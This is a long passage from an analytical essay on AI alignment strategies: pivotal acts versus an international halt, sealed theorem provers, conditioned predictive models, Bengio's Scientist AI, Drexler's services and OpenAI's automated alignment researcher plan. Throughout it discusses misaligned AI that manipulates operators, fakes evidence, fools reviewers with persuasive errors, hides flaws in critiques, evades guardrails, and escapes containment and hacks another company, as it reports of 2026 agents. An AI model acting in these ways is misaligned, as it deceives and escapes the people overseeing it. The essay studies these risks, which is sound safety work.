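The claim that a powerful enough AI can't be passively safe is stronger. Yudkowsky says that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. Likewise, an AI that can invent machines to find and destroy chips could also invent machines to kill people. He compares such an AI to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only as long as its design works.

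Christiano instead expects early systems to learn many smaller tasks with quick feedback, and then combine these skills in large projects alongside people. Each system might then be less dangerous than a lone superhuman inventor, but the whole project might still not be passively safe. Recent events fit Yudkowsky's claim better. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of containment that summer and hacked into another company. Those agents were far from able to destroy the world's chips, so AI systems evidently stop being passively safe long before they can perform a decisive feat of engineering.

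Yudkowsky also relies on the fact that nobody has named a pivotal weak act. He explains this by saying that none exists and that there is no reason why one should. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely people were to find and announce such an act if one existed. Someone who starts out 30 percent confident that one exists should drop to about 4 percent if a search had a 90 percent chance of revealing it, or to about 18 percent if the chance was 50 percent.

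If a weak decisive act existed, the chance that someone would have publicly identified it was probably not very high. Few people have looked, and most of the searching happened before today's AI systems existed. People who know of an act may also keep quiet about it, as Yudkowsky does. The case against weak acts therefore depends mainly on his premises.

### Persuasion, evidence and inspection

Yudkowsky's example of a weak act is having GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's upcoming language model, post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

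Stronger persuasion might work. An AI could write an article so clear that every reader would understand alignment well enough not to build a destructive AI by accident. But an AI that understood its readers this well could also manipulate its operators, so the task is not weak in Yudkowsky's sense.

Gathering evidence needs less of that ability. An AI could search for ways AI systems go wrong, and people could then try to reproduce each failure. Mistakes would matter less here than in most safety work. If half of the reported failures were false alarms, researchers would waste some time, whereas one false assurance of safety could be fatal. Confirming that a system fails is also usually easier than proving that it can't.

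Critch proposed something similar in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those people can then help bring in regulation. The danger is that a government that sees how powerful AI has become will instead decide to build its own before a more careless country does.

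Another candidate is helping governments check that others are keeping to an agreement to restrict AI. MIRI points out that this is easier if they know where the chips are and how people use them. An AI could perhaps help engineers design monitors for those chips. This would be ordinary engineering, and the AI would not have to persuade anyone or release anything into the air. But the monitors would be pivotal in Arbital's strict sense only if a lack of verification were the last obstacle to an agreement, and they would change very little if governments didn't want one.

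Each of these acts depends on people doing the rest. "There are no pivotal weak acts" therefore seems too strong as a general rule, because a small contribution can be decisive when governments are almost ready to act. The claim is much more convincing for a laboratory acting alone, since nobody has described a weak AI that could stop the other developers without their governments' help.

### Critch's objections

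In an April 2022 post, Critch argues against intending to perform a pivotal act, whether or not anyone carries it out. He imagines an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. It might use hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, media campaigns that turn the law against competitors, or threats.

Such an institution would have to hire people who can tolerate a very hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other organisations would not want to work with it. As the team grew and its members knew each other less well, they would suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. If they ever got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could shut them down. In his later post, Critch adds that the head of such a company would have to wonder whether an employee might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it according to their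 own idea of the greater good.

The plan would also alarm other laboratories. They would learn of it as staff changed jobs, and would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety. They would then try harder to reach AGI first and take more risks, speeding up the race that the plan was meant to protect the world from.

Christiano argues that an AI strong enough to restrict everyone's computers would also let its owner dictate a new world order, and that governments would be right to treat this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond.

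Defenders of pivotal acts answer that a cautious, "safer" policy may make a project less likely to cause a disaster without making a disaster any less likely to happen. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to consider a pivotal act may avoid causing a disaster itself but fail to stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world.

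This reply works if nobody else can stop the careless laboratory, but Critch thinks someone else can. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that the world can't allow unsafe projects to continue indefinitely. In his view, the usual argument for pivotal acts makes the simple mistake of inferring from this that the first laboratory to build AGI must stop the others itself. He would like humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI companies to build the means of doing so.

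Critch's alternative, a "pivotal process", would divide the work. One country might design devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, others might install them in their own territory, and companies might make the internet much more secure. No single institution would transform the world overnight, so there would be less cause for alarm. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult and does not predict success.

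Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how alarming any sufficient act would be.

Other commenters saw the same problem in specific parts of the proposal. A system that detects rogue AI has to examine a lot of complicated data and accept frequent updates, so a clever AI could probably hack it. One commenter thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would in practice be something like a missile, so if the network wrongly detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it might fire a missile at a nuclear power.

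These are good objections to the network, but they apply at least as well to a laboratory's secret machines, which would cross the same borders without anyone's permission. A process also gives people a chance to notice a bad design and change it.

The deeper disagreement is about politics. A commenter on Critch's first post argued that people favour pivotal acts because they doubt that anyone can persuade the United Nations, or any similar body, to act in time, not because they are making a logical mistake. The commenter added that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another commenter described a trade-off in which the less technical ability people have, the more political ability they need, and vice versa. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, someone who ruled the world would need no technical ability, and everyone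 else needs some of both.

Christiano argued that Yudkowsky must give the pivotal act only a small chance of success, because he thinks a powerful AI would very probably kill everyone. If that chance is, say, 2 percent, Yudkowsky should prefer the act to ordinary politics only if he is sure that politics has less than a 2 percent chance. Christiano agreed that a worldwide restriction on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought its chance was much higher than 2 percent and doubted that Yudkowsky knew enough about government to be so confident.

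### Replacing a vague problem with a clear one

The commenter who called pivotal acts a "wrong-way reduction" argued more broadly, in the discussion under *Pivotal acts means something specific*, that people make a complex system safe mostly by intervening in many places. A nuclear power plant, for example, has layers of defence that stop one failure from causing another. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody would plan a plant's safety around that. The commenter also expected developers to want some kinds of alignment anyway, because aligned systems often perform better, though this might not be enough.

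Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that general rules about complex systems are weak evidence about AGI, which has no close precedent, and that if AGI is an exception, people who trust the rule will die. In his view, the clear problem only looks harder because its difficulties are visible, while a vague plan of many small improvements can feel more hopeful because nobody has had to explain how they add up to safety.

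Bensinger is right that a vague plan can hide a missing step, and it is fair to ask anyone with a plan how the danger would end. But the answer doesn't have to be a single act. The comparison with a power plant also has a weakness, because a plant's operator controls the whole plant. Layers of defence at one AI laboratory don't prevent an accident at another that has none, unless someone can make the second laboratory install them.

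### From the pivotal act to an international halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also helps lead MIRI, now ask governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in *TIME* in 2023. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. *Announcing* (2026) describes MIRI's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt, and mentions an article in *The Hill* asking the United States to lead one.

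MIRI's governance researchers have drafted an agreement that would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will does not yet exist.

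This is less of a reversal than it looks. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the disaster, but he made an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. Such a halt has roughly the same purpose as burning all GPUs, but it would rely on inspectors instead of nanomachines.

It does weaken Yudkowsky's earlier argument. If an agreement could stop every developer today, people can already stop them and lack only the will. Yudkowsky could answer that an act is unavailable if people refuse to perform it, even if they are able to. But no amount of engineering skill in an AI supplies political will, and a weak AI might help to create some by producing good evidence.

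The halt requires almost no progress on alignment, since nobody has to align a superintelligence until research resumes, but it requires a great deal from governments. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons. He said a few great powers could control those because uranium is scarce, enrichment is difficult, and a bomb doesn't produce more and more wealth before suddenly destroying the atmosphere. In the same conversation, the researcher Carl Shulman added that the biological weapons treaty had no means of verification and failed, while the nuclear and chemical treaties had them and worked.

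Better software is another difficulty. Ngo cited an estimate that software improvements had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44 over seven years. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,300 after seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers might keep control for that long if they held all the specialised chips, but he worried about a new kind of AI that would force them to track individual GPUs.

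A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the rate might be as high as 60-fold per year. At that rate, work that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 1,700 after one year and 28 after two. A ban on research should slow this down, and that may be the best reason to include one. But what researchers are thinking about is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

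Miotti reports that a bill to prohibit superintelligence went before the British Parliament in September 2026, and that two American legislators have announced a similar one. But several heads of AI companies have called only for a slower pace.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote an assessment of AI risk for the American government, are sceptical of a treaty. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), they told Liron Shapira that the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that they saw no chance of that. They expect the American and Chinese leaders to make a direct deal after a disaster, such as a month-long power cut that kills two million people. If they are right, leaders may not be willing to halt AI until an AI has done enormous damage, which may be too late.

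### The four tests

Burning all the GPUs once would not be enough, because factories would make more. The machines would have to keep destroying chips, or someone would have to use the delay to remove the danger. Bensinger counts a delay as pivotal only if it can last as long as necessary or comes with a second plan that works in the time available. One commenter's second plan is to solve alignment during a ten-year delay, which should be easier for people who have seen what AGI looks like. But with no GPUs left, alignment researchers would have to go back to working mostly on theory.

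The act is easier than full competitiveness in some ways. The AI could cost a hundred times as much to run as a rival's, and it would not need customers or a full account of human values. It would still have to invent technology that humans cannot and operate it safely worldwide. A developer that could make such an AI safe would already have solved much of the problem it hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise, since he thinks nobody is on course to meet even his very low standard.

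The developer has to align the AI and use it before others catch up, which Yudkowsky estimates will happen within two years and perhaps within three months. The developer would also have to keep the plan secret from governments that would regard it as an attack. A halt has a different deadline, since governments would have to agree on it while dangerous AI still needs a large and visible number of chips.

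The developer needs to know before releasing the machines that they will destroy only chips, though success would be easy to see afterwards because computers would stop working. It could test a few machines in a sealed room but couldn't rehearse the worldwide release, and an AI that meant to betray the developer could behave well until then. Christiano thinks people could check much of an AI's work, because in almost every field it is far easier to verify a design than to invent it. Yudkowsky doubts that this holds for designs no human could have produced. Inspectors enforcing a halt would have the simpler job of finding chips and checking what they are being used for, but according to the Harrises, the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm confidently that China has stopped.

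## Systems that only prove, predict or answer

An AI that scans brains or destroys chips has to act on the physical world, so its developers must worry about everything else it could do there. Some researchers would limit the AI's output instead. The AI could be as intelligent as anyone can make it, but it would give people only proofs, predictions or answers, and people would decide what to do next.

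### A sealed theorem prover

An Arbital dialogue describes the extreme case. Alice and Bob look for a way to confine an untrusted oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They keep finding ways for it to break out, and they end with a machine that can do almost nothing except search for proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. People choose the theorems in advance, and a program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only which theorems the machine has proved.

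This setup gives a hostile AI few ways to influence its operators. It can't choose the subject, and it can't pass off a false proof, because checking a formal proof takes no judgement. Hiding a message in a valid proof would achieve nothing, since nobody will read the proof. A list of twenty theorems gives the operators at most twenty yes-or-no answers, which is too little information to persuade them of anything. The AI could withhold a proof, so the operators can't conclude anything when a theorem is marked "not proved". They can rely on "proved" as long as the checker and the seal work, however badly aligned the AI is.

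Nobody has found a way to end the danger from AI by learning that particular theorems are provable. If the machine settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, AI developers would carry on as before. Mathematics helps alignment research, but a few extra theorems would contribute little, and mathematicians often learn more from a proof than from knowing that one exists.

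A proof that a certain AI design is safe would be more useful. But someone would first have to define "safe" in the language of set theory, for a machine that acts among people, and anyone who could do that would already have solved much of the alignment problem. How best to use the oracle remains an open question, and according to Arbital, MIRI would give it high priority if someone thought of a clever enough use.

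The operators could get more out of the machine by reading its proofs or by asking for something other than proofs, but either way people would be reading what an untrusted AI has written. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) doubt that formal checking would make this safe, because people know how to verify almost none of the things they want from a powerful AI, and any checking system probably has weaknesses, especially if a person ever sees the output.

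### Predicting what a researcher would write

Evan Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, and his co-authors would rather control whose writing the AI imitates. Developers train a language model to predict how a document continues from its opening lines. If the model only predicts, users can steer it by choosing the opening, which Hubinger and his co-authors call conditioning. Someone who wants alignment research could supply the title of a good researcher's future paper and read the model's prediction of the rest.

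They think a predictor would be easier to align than other powerful systems because prediction is a simple objective. Its writing should also be fairly safe as long as it imitates people, since human researchers rarely write papers to take over the world.

Choosing the opening is hard. When researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what such an article would contain. When they used the title of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model announced a full solution but then described only what the report would cover. The model had predicted an article that claims to solve alignment, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was its best attempt.

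The problem becomes more serious as models improve. The better the work a user asks for, the more likely the model is to predict an AI author. An exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. GPT-3.5 already showed a mild form of this when it ended an article on the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer".

For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a misaligned superintelligence that would produce whatever document the user describes. If human researchers would produce that document one time in ten, there is about a 1 percent chance that the predicted author is the AI. If they would produce it one time in 10,000, the chance rises to about 91 percent. The request becomes dangerous roughly when humans are as unlikely to succeed as the AI is to exist.

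A misaligned superintelligence might well publish alignment research that misleads its readers, and the predictor would imitate that research. The predictor could do harm this way without being superintelligent, just as a human researcher would be a bad adviser if they tried hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that without some remedy, the method works only if misaligned AI was already unlikely, and people hardly need the method in that case.

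They consider several remedies. A user could ask for research from an imagined future in which a nuclear war has stopped AI development but enough alignment researchers have survived to continue their work. This helps only partly, because a hostile superintelligence that already exists could have faked the evidence of the war. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, but a superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants.

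Users could also split the research into short pieces and have the model predict many of them separately. But they couldn't use one result as the starting point for the next, because a year of research that appears overnight looks even more like the work of an AI. And if each run independently has a 1 percent chance of imitating a hostile AI, a hundred runs would produce one such imitation on average.

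The last remedy is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues would limit requests to what a group of highly capable people could achieve in perhaps five years under perfect conditions. Within that limit, users should never ask for better work than the model can produce, since this adds danger without improving the result. Users could make increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve.

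This limit still leaves room for useful work. A model that always imitated a researcher on a good day, well rested and in a good mood, could be much more productive than the real person. The hope is that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world will be below the limit, and that people can use them to align the systems above it.

All of this assumes the system is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was plausible for the language models of the time, even those trained further to be helpful, but they weren't sure. If the further training turns a predictor into something that pursues goals, their precautions no longer apply.

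### An AI that explains without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the further training typically does give a language model goals. It proposes a system without goals, called Scientist AI.

They describe an agent as having intelligence, goals, and affordances, which are the ways it can act on the world. They think an AI needs all three to escape human control, so they would remove the goals, minimize the affordances, and let the intelligence grow. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns how likely a photograph is to show a cat has no goal, but its designers would give it a preference if they weighted cats twice as heavily as dogs.

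Scientist AI would have two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories by weight. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and an action has an 8 percent chance of causing a disaster under one and no chance under the other. The machine should return 4 percent. An ordinary neural network might have settled on the theory in which the action is harmless.

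The system would also distinguish "X is true" from "someone wrote X". It would treat an essay in its data as an observation to explain: the claim might be true, or the writer might have been mistaken or lying. A predictor shows its users what a researcher would write, but Scientist AI is supposed to estimate how likely the research is to be correct. If it can do that, it matters much less whether the most likely author is a human or an AI.

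This is the most attractive and most doubtful part of the plan. Researchers call the problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has learned about the world and not just what a camera or a document would show. Hubinger and colleagues designed their method for a world in which nobody can do this. Bengio and colleagues expect a preference for short causal explanations to help separate what is true from what people say. Their plan avoids the limit on prediction only if they are right.

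The design includes several precautions against goals that emerge by accident. Training uses a fixed dataset, so the system can't improve its score by changing the world. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. Each question normally has one correct probability, so the system can't choose among correct answers to suit a goal. If a question's assumptions contradict each other, any answer is formally valid, so the system has to reject such questions.

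Even a harmless-looking forecast can change what it predicts. If investors trust a prediction that a share price will fall, they will sell and make it fall. A system that can choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts has some power over the future, even if it only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking it for probabilities in an imagined world where its answer has no effect.

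Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would get very little weight, because it would be longer. Ten extra bits of instructions divide its starting weight by 1,024. But the argument applies to exact probabilities, and a real neural network can only approximate them. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, but the firm guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power. With any finite amount, a hidden goal could influence the answers through the remaining error. They acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

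### What Scientist AI would do

The system could help with science by repeatedly proposing theories, suggesting the experiments most likely to show which theory is right, and updating the weight it gives each theory after people run the experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that research on most questions doesn't need a more agentic system than this. They would also use the system to help design safer superintelligent AI, a task they consider especially dangerous to give to agents.

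The third use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. This makes the guardrail cautious when a rule is ambiguous, but the threshold has to be very low when agents take many actions. If the guardrail lets through actions with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and agents take a million such actions a day, there will be about one disaster a day on average. A much lower threshold would also block more useful actions.

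Bengio and colleagues also say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a cleverer agent could find a way around it. This is close to requiring full competitiveness. A developer who wants to guard the most powerful agents needs a safe system that matches them in intelligence, though not in the ability to act, and has to pay for both systems.

Bengio and colleagues had not built the full system when they published the plan in February 2025. Researchers had used related methods to find causal theories in narrow fields, but as far as Bengio and colleagues knew, only with neural networks much smaller than the leading AI models. AI systems with an explicit model of their environment had done best in games such as Go, where the rules are short and given to the system. They had generally done less well when they had to learn how their environment works, as Scientist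 AI would have to do for the whole world.

As a short-term measure, the group planned to adapt an existing language model to explain possible harms and estimate their probability. This could provide a working guardrail much sooner. But the existing model would already have been trained to imitate people, which the long-term version would avoid by training from scratch. A good result with the adapted model would therefore be little evidence that the long-term version works.

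### Drexler's services

Hubinger and colleagues accept that their predictors will eventually be weaker than agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed that safe systems have to be weaker. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a task for its users. Together, the services could eventually do everything that a general superintelligent agent could do. One of them would develop new services, so the collection could expand without a single agent in charge.

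Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A translator could become superhuman and still do nothing but translate. It could also know a great deal about the world, including people, because that knowledge improves translations. A behaviorist genie's knowledge of human minds has to be limited, whereas Drexler would limit only the task. Limiting only the task fits much better with how developers train AI today.

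Drexler also argued that careful developers need not be slow. AI services could automate AI research while people guide and monitor the work without taking part in its fastest steps. In engineering, he thought human oversight adds value, since customers want designs that suit them. He also thought that general agents would offer no compelling benefit to justify their risks, and that competition would give people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. If he is right, a developer of bounded services doesn't need a lower bar, because its products can compete.

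AI development has not closely matched this picture. By early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that plan and act by themselves across almost all the tasks people do. In 2026 such agents were running alignment experiments. Companies evidently see value in a system that can take on a whole project without someone first dividing it into services. One possible reason, which Hubinger and colleagues had already identified, is that an agent may manage its own time and attention better. They didn't expect this advantage to be decisive while AI stayed within human limits.

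A weaker form of Drexler's view can still be defended, because he counted agents among the products that provide services. An agent that fixes one fault in a program and then stops is doing a bounded task for a customer. The spread of agents is therefore good evidence against his claim that they would offer no compelling value, but weaker evidence against his claim that bounded services could do the same work. Developers may have chosen agents for convenience, without testing whether a set of narrower services would do as well.

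Limiting a system to a bounded task offers little protection if the system is a general agent. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 went well beyond what their developers wanted. Drexler himself warned that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers needed to study how to prevent agent-like behavior from emerging among the services.

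The four designs give up different amounts of usefulness for their safety.

| System | Output allowed | Danger removed | Use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed theorem prover | Whether it has proved a theorem chosen in advance | Manipulation through its answers | Almost everything, including the proofs |
| Predictor of human researchers | Text that people could plausibly have written | Goals of its own, if it really is a predictor | Work beyond the best human groups |
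| Scientist AI | Probabilities of answers | Lasting goals and direct action, if the design works | Acting without people or another AI |
| Bounded services | The result of one task | Open-ended goals | Little, according to Drexler; convenience, judging by the market |

### The four tests

Building one of these systems would not by itself end the danger. A predictor might write an excellent paper on alignment, but less careful developers could ignore it. Other teams would also soon have equally good predictors, and a reckless request costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a team member who asks about their own great-grandchildren out of curiosity and receives text from a hostile superintelligence. Scientist AI is just as easy to misuse. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer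 and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this takes laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards.

A predictor might do more good by giving a warning. If it forecasts that releasing a new AI will lead to ruin, people can probably believe it, and the developers might decide not to release the AI. A forecast that the world will look wonderful after the release is worthless, because a hostile AI could make the world look wonderful to every camera. A warning would be one of the weak acts that could prove decisive, but only if the developers listened.

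The designs differ greatly in how much easier they make the work. The theorem prover needs no alignment at all. A predictor needs only a simple objective and may not differ much from existing models, but its developers must ensure that later training doesn't give it goals. Scientist AI needs a new training method and a way to separate what is true from what people write. To guard the leading agents, it must also be as capable as they are.

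A predictive model good enough to predict a full solution to alignment would also be good enough to speed up the development of dangerous AI, so its owners would have little time to use it. They could save time by asking for the whole solution at once, but that request is the most likely to make the model predict text written by a hostile AI. Smaller requests are safer but give rivals longer to catch up. Bengio and colleagues would develop the quick guardrail and the full design in parallel, so that some protection is ready whenever dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives early, the only protection will be the guardrail, which is an adapted language model.

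Apart from the theorem prover, these systems produce answers that people can't check mechanically. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter observed that if developers reward an AI for research that reviewers like, they also reward research that fools reviewers. An AI that only imitates existing research has an advantage here, because nobody would have selected its mistakes for being persuasive. It loses this advantage if the author it predicts is a hostile AI.

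The probabilities from Scientist AI are easy to test on ordinary questions. If it gives a 10 percent chance to each of a thousand events, about a hundred of them should happen. Its probabilities for rare disasters are much harder to test. To be 95 percent confident that a kind of action causes a disaster less than once in a million times, people would have to observe about three million such actions without a disaster. Those actions would also have to resemble later ones, which is hard to ensure if the agents keep getting more capable.

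## An AI system good enough to do alignment research

Hubinger and colleagues hoped their predictor could produce alignment research, among other things. In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, had already proposed building an AI system for this purpose. He suspected that people might not be able to find a complete solution to the alignment problem by themselves. They could pursue the smaller goal of building an AI aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. Leike called this a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that people can already use. An alignment MVP would help people align a better system, which would then help them align an even better one. If a full solution exists, they might eventually reach it this way.

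### Why matching human experts might be enough

The system would not have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try many more things at once. In 2022 Leike's team had more promising projects than people to work on them. With an alignment MVP, a company could make progress by buying more chips, without having to find more talented people.

People would still have to judge the system's ideas, but Leike finds it much easier to tell whether an idea is promising than to come up with one. If people can recognise a good proposal, perhaps with help from an AI they already trust, existing training methods based on human ratings might align the system well enough. If they can't, nobody will know which of the human researchers' proposals to adopt either.

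Leike also thought the system could be very helpful without any contact with the real world or the open internet, and without being fully aligned. It could leave out much of what it knows about a subject, as long as it sometimes told people something useful. That standard is reasonable if the system is merely unreliable, but much less so if it chooses what to leave out to mislead people.

### The best of a million ideas

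Leike asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000, to show what a machine could gain by generating many ideas. He didn't quantify the gain, but a simple model gives an illustrative figure.

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, and a reviewer scores every idea. The scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, where 1 is a perfect reviewer and 0 a useless one. Among 100 ideas, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the expected quality of that idea will be only half as far above average, about 1.25 standard deviations, because the correlation is 0.5. Among 1,000,000 ideas, the highest score will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the expected quality of that idea about 2.4.

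An idea 1.25 standard deviations above average is better than about 89 percent of ideas, and one 2.4 standard deviations above average is better than about 99 percent. But the system had to produce 10,000 times as many ideas to roughly double the gain from 1.25 to 2.4, and a perfect reviewer would find an idea as good as the 2.4 one among only 80.

The gain can also disappear if the reviewer's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that an idea with an extreme score is almost certainly better than average. But suppose one idea in 10,000 contains a mistake so persuasive that the reviewer scores it above every sound idea, although its quality is only average. A batch of 100 ideas will probably contain no such mistake, but a batch of 1,000,000 will contain about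 a hundred, and the highest-scoring idea will have one of them.

| Number of ideas | Expected quality of the top-scored idea, with normal errors | The same, with one persuasive mistake in 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | About 0 |

With such a reviewer, it's best to stop at about a thousand ideas. Beyond that, the best sound idea improves too little to make up for the growing risk that the reviewer ranks a persuasive but mistaken idea highest, which eliminates the whole gain.

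The problem gets worse if the developers train the system on the reviewer's scores, because the ideas are then no longer a random sample. Leike told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that training on human ratings teaches a system to avoid the mistakes people would find, whereas its developers want it to avoid every mistake it can recognise. If training made one idea in ten a persuasive mistake, the highest-scoring idea in even a batch of 100 would almost certainly be such a mistake.

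Leike's answer is that reviewers should be very strict. Ideas are easy to generate, so they can reject most of the good ones as long as they almost never accept a bad one. He doubted that people could be strict enough alone, but he was optimistic about people working with an AI that points out flaws.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted the plan the next year. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

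To align this researcher, the team planned to train it with help from other AI systems, which would point out flaws that human raters might miss. The team would then search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the system's internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned systems to test whether its methods caught them. Leike told Wiblin that the team had to keep its training methods separate from its checking methods, because a system can pass a test it has trained on without being aligned in general.

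In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, the podcaster Daniel Filan asked which tasks the automated researcher would take over. Leike mentioned ordinary engineering, such as writing and running experiments, and the harder work of deciding what to investigate. He expected the AI industry to automate the engineering anyway, so his team would concentrate on automating the decisions. Eventually he wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, they can finish at most ten times as many projects, however fast the AI is, while doing only a thousandth would raise that limit to a thousand times as many.

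Filan doubted that a system could choose the next experiment without pursuing a long-term goal, such as solving alignment in four years. Leike replied that developers could describe the goal in the system's instructions and reward each step as soon as a person had judged it, rather than waiting years to see how the research turned out. He accepted that a system trained on whole projects might be more capable, but he thought alignment research could tolerate the loss in capability.

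The team also needed to know whether an AI assistant reports the flaws it detects. Leike described a test that uses a good piece of work, such as a computer program, and a copy with a hidden fault. Researchers train one version of a model to tell the two apart and ask another version to write a critique. If the first version picks out the faulty copy 90 percent of the time but the critiques mention the fault only 40 percent of the time, the assistant is leaving out much of what the model can detect. A small gap would be more reassuring, since a model that can plant a fault can presumably recognise it.

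This system was already more ambitious than the one Leike had described in 2022. A system that runs its own experiments needs access to computers, so it is harder to isolate than one that only suggests ideas. Leike wanted to measure how well such a model could lie, break through security, or persuade an engineer to copy it to another machine, and to compare these skills with its usefulness for research.

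OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. In 2023 Leike had told Wiblin he was confident that the team could get even more than the promised 20 percent of computing power if it had a good plan for using it. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported that the team never got anywhere near 20 percent. According to about six unnamed sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or most of it at the end.

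OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams. Kahn's sources could be biased in the team's favour, but Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. The team had less than a year to build an alignment MVP, so its end is little evidence of whether one would work. But it does show that a company can agree the research is vital and still give the computing power to something else, which matters a great deal for a plan whose main attraction is that it turns computing power into research.

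Leike moved to Anthropic, which now pursues the idea publicly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could help align themselves, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tests agents on ten kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's aim is broader, and Fortune (2026) reports that it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, one that can set its own research questions.

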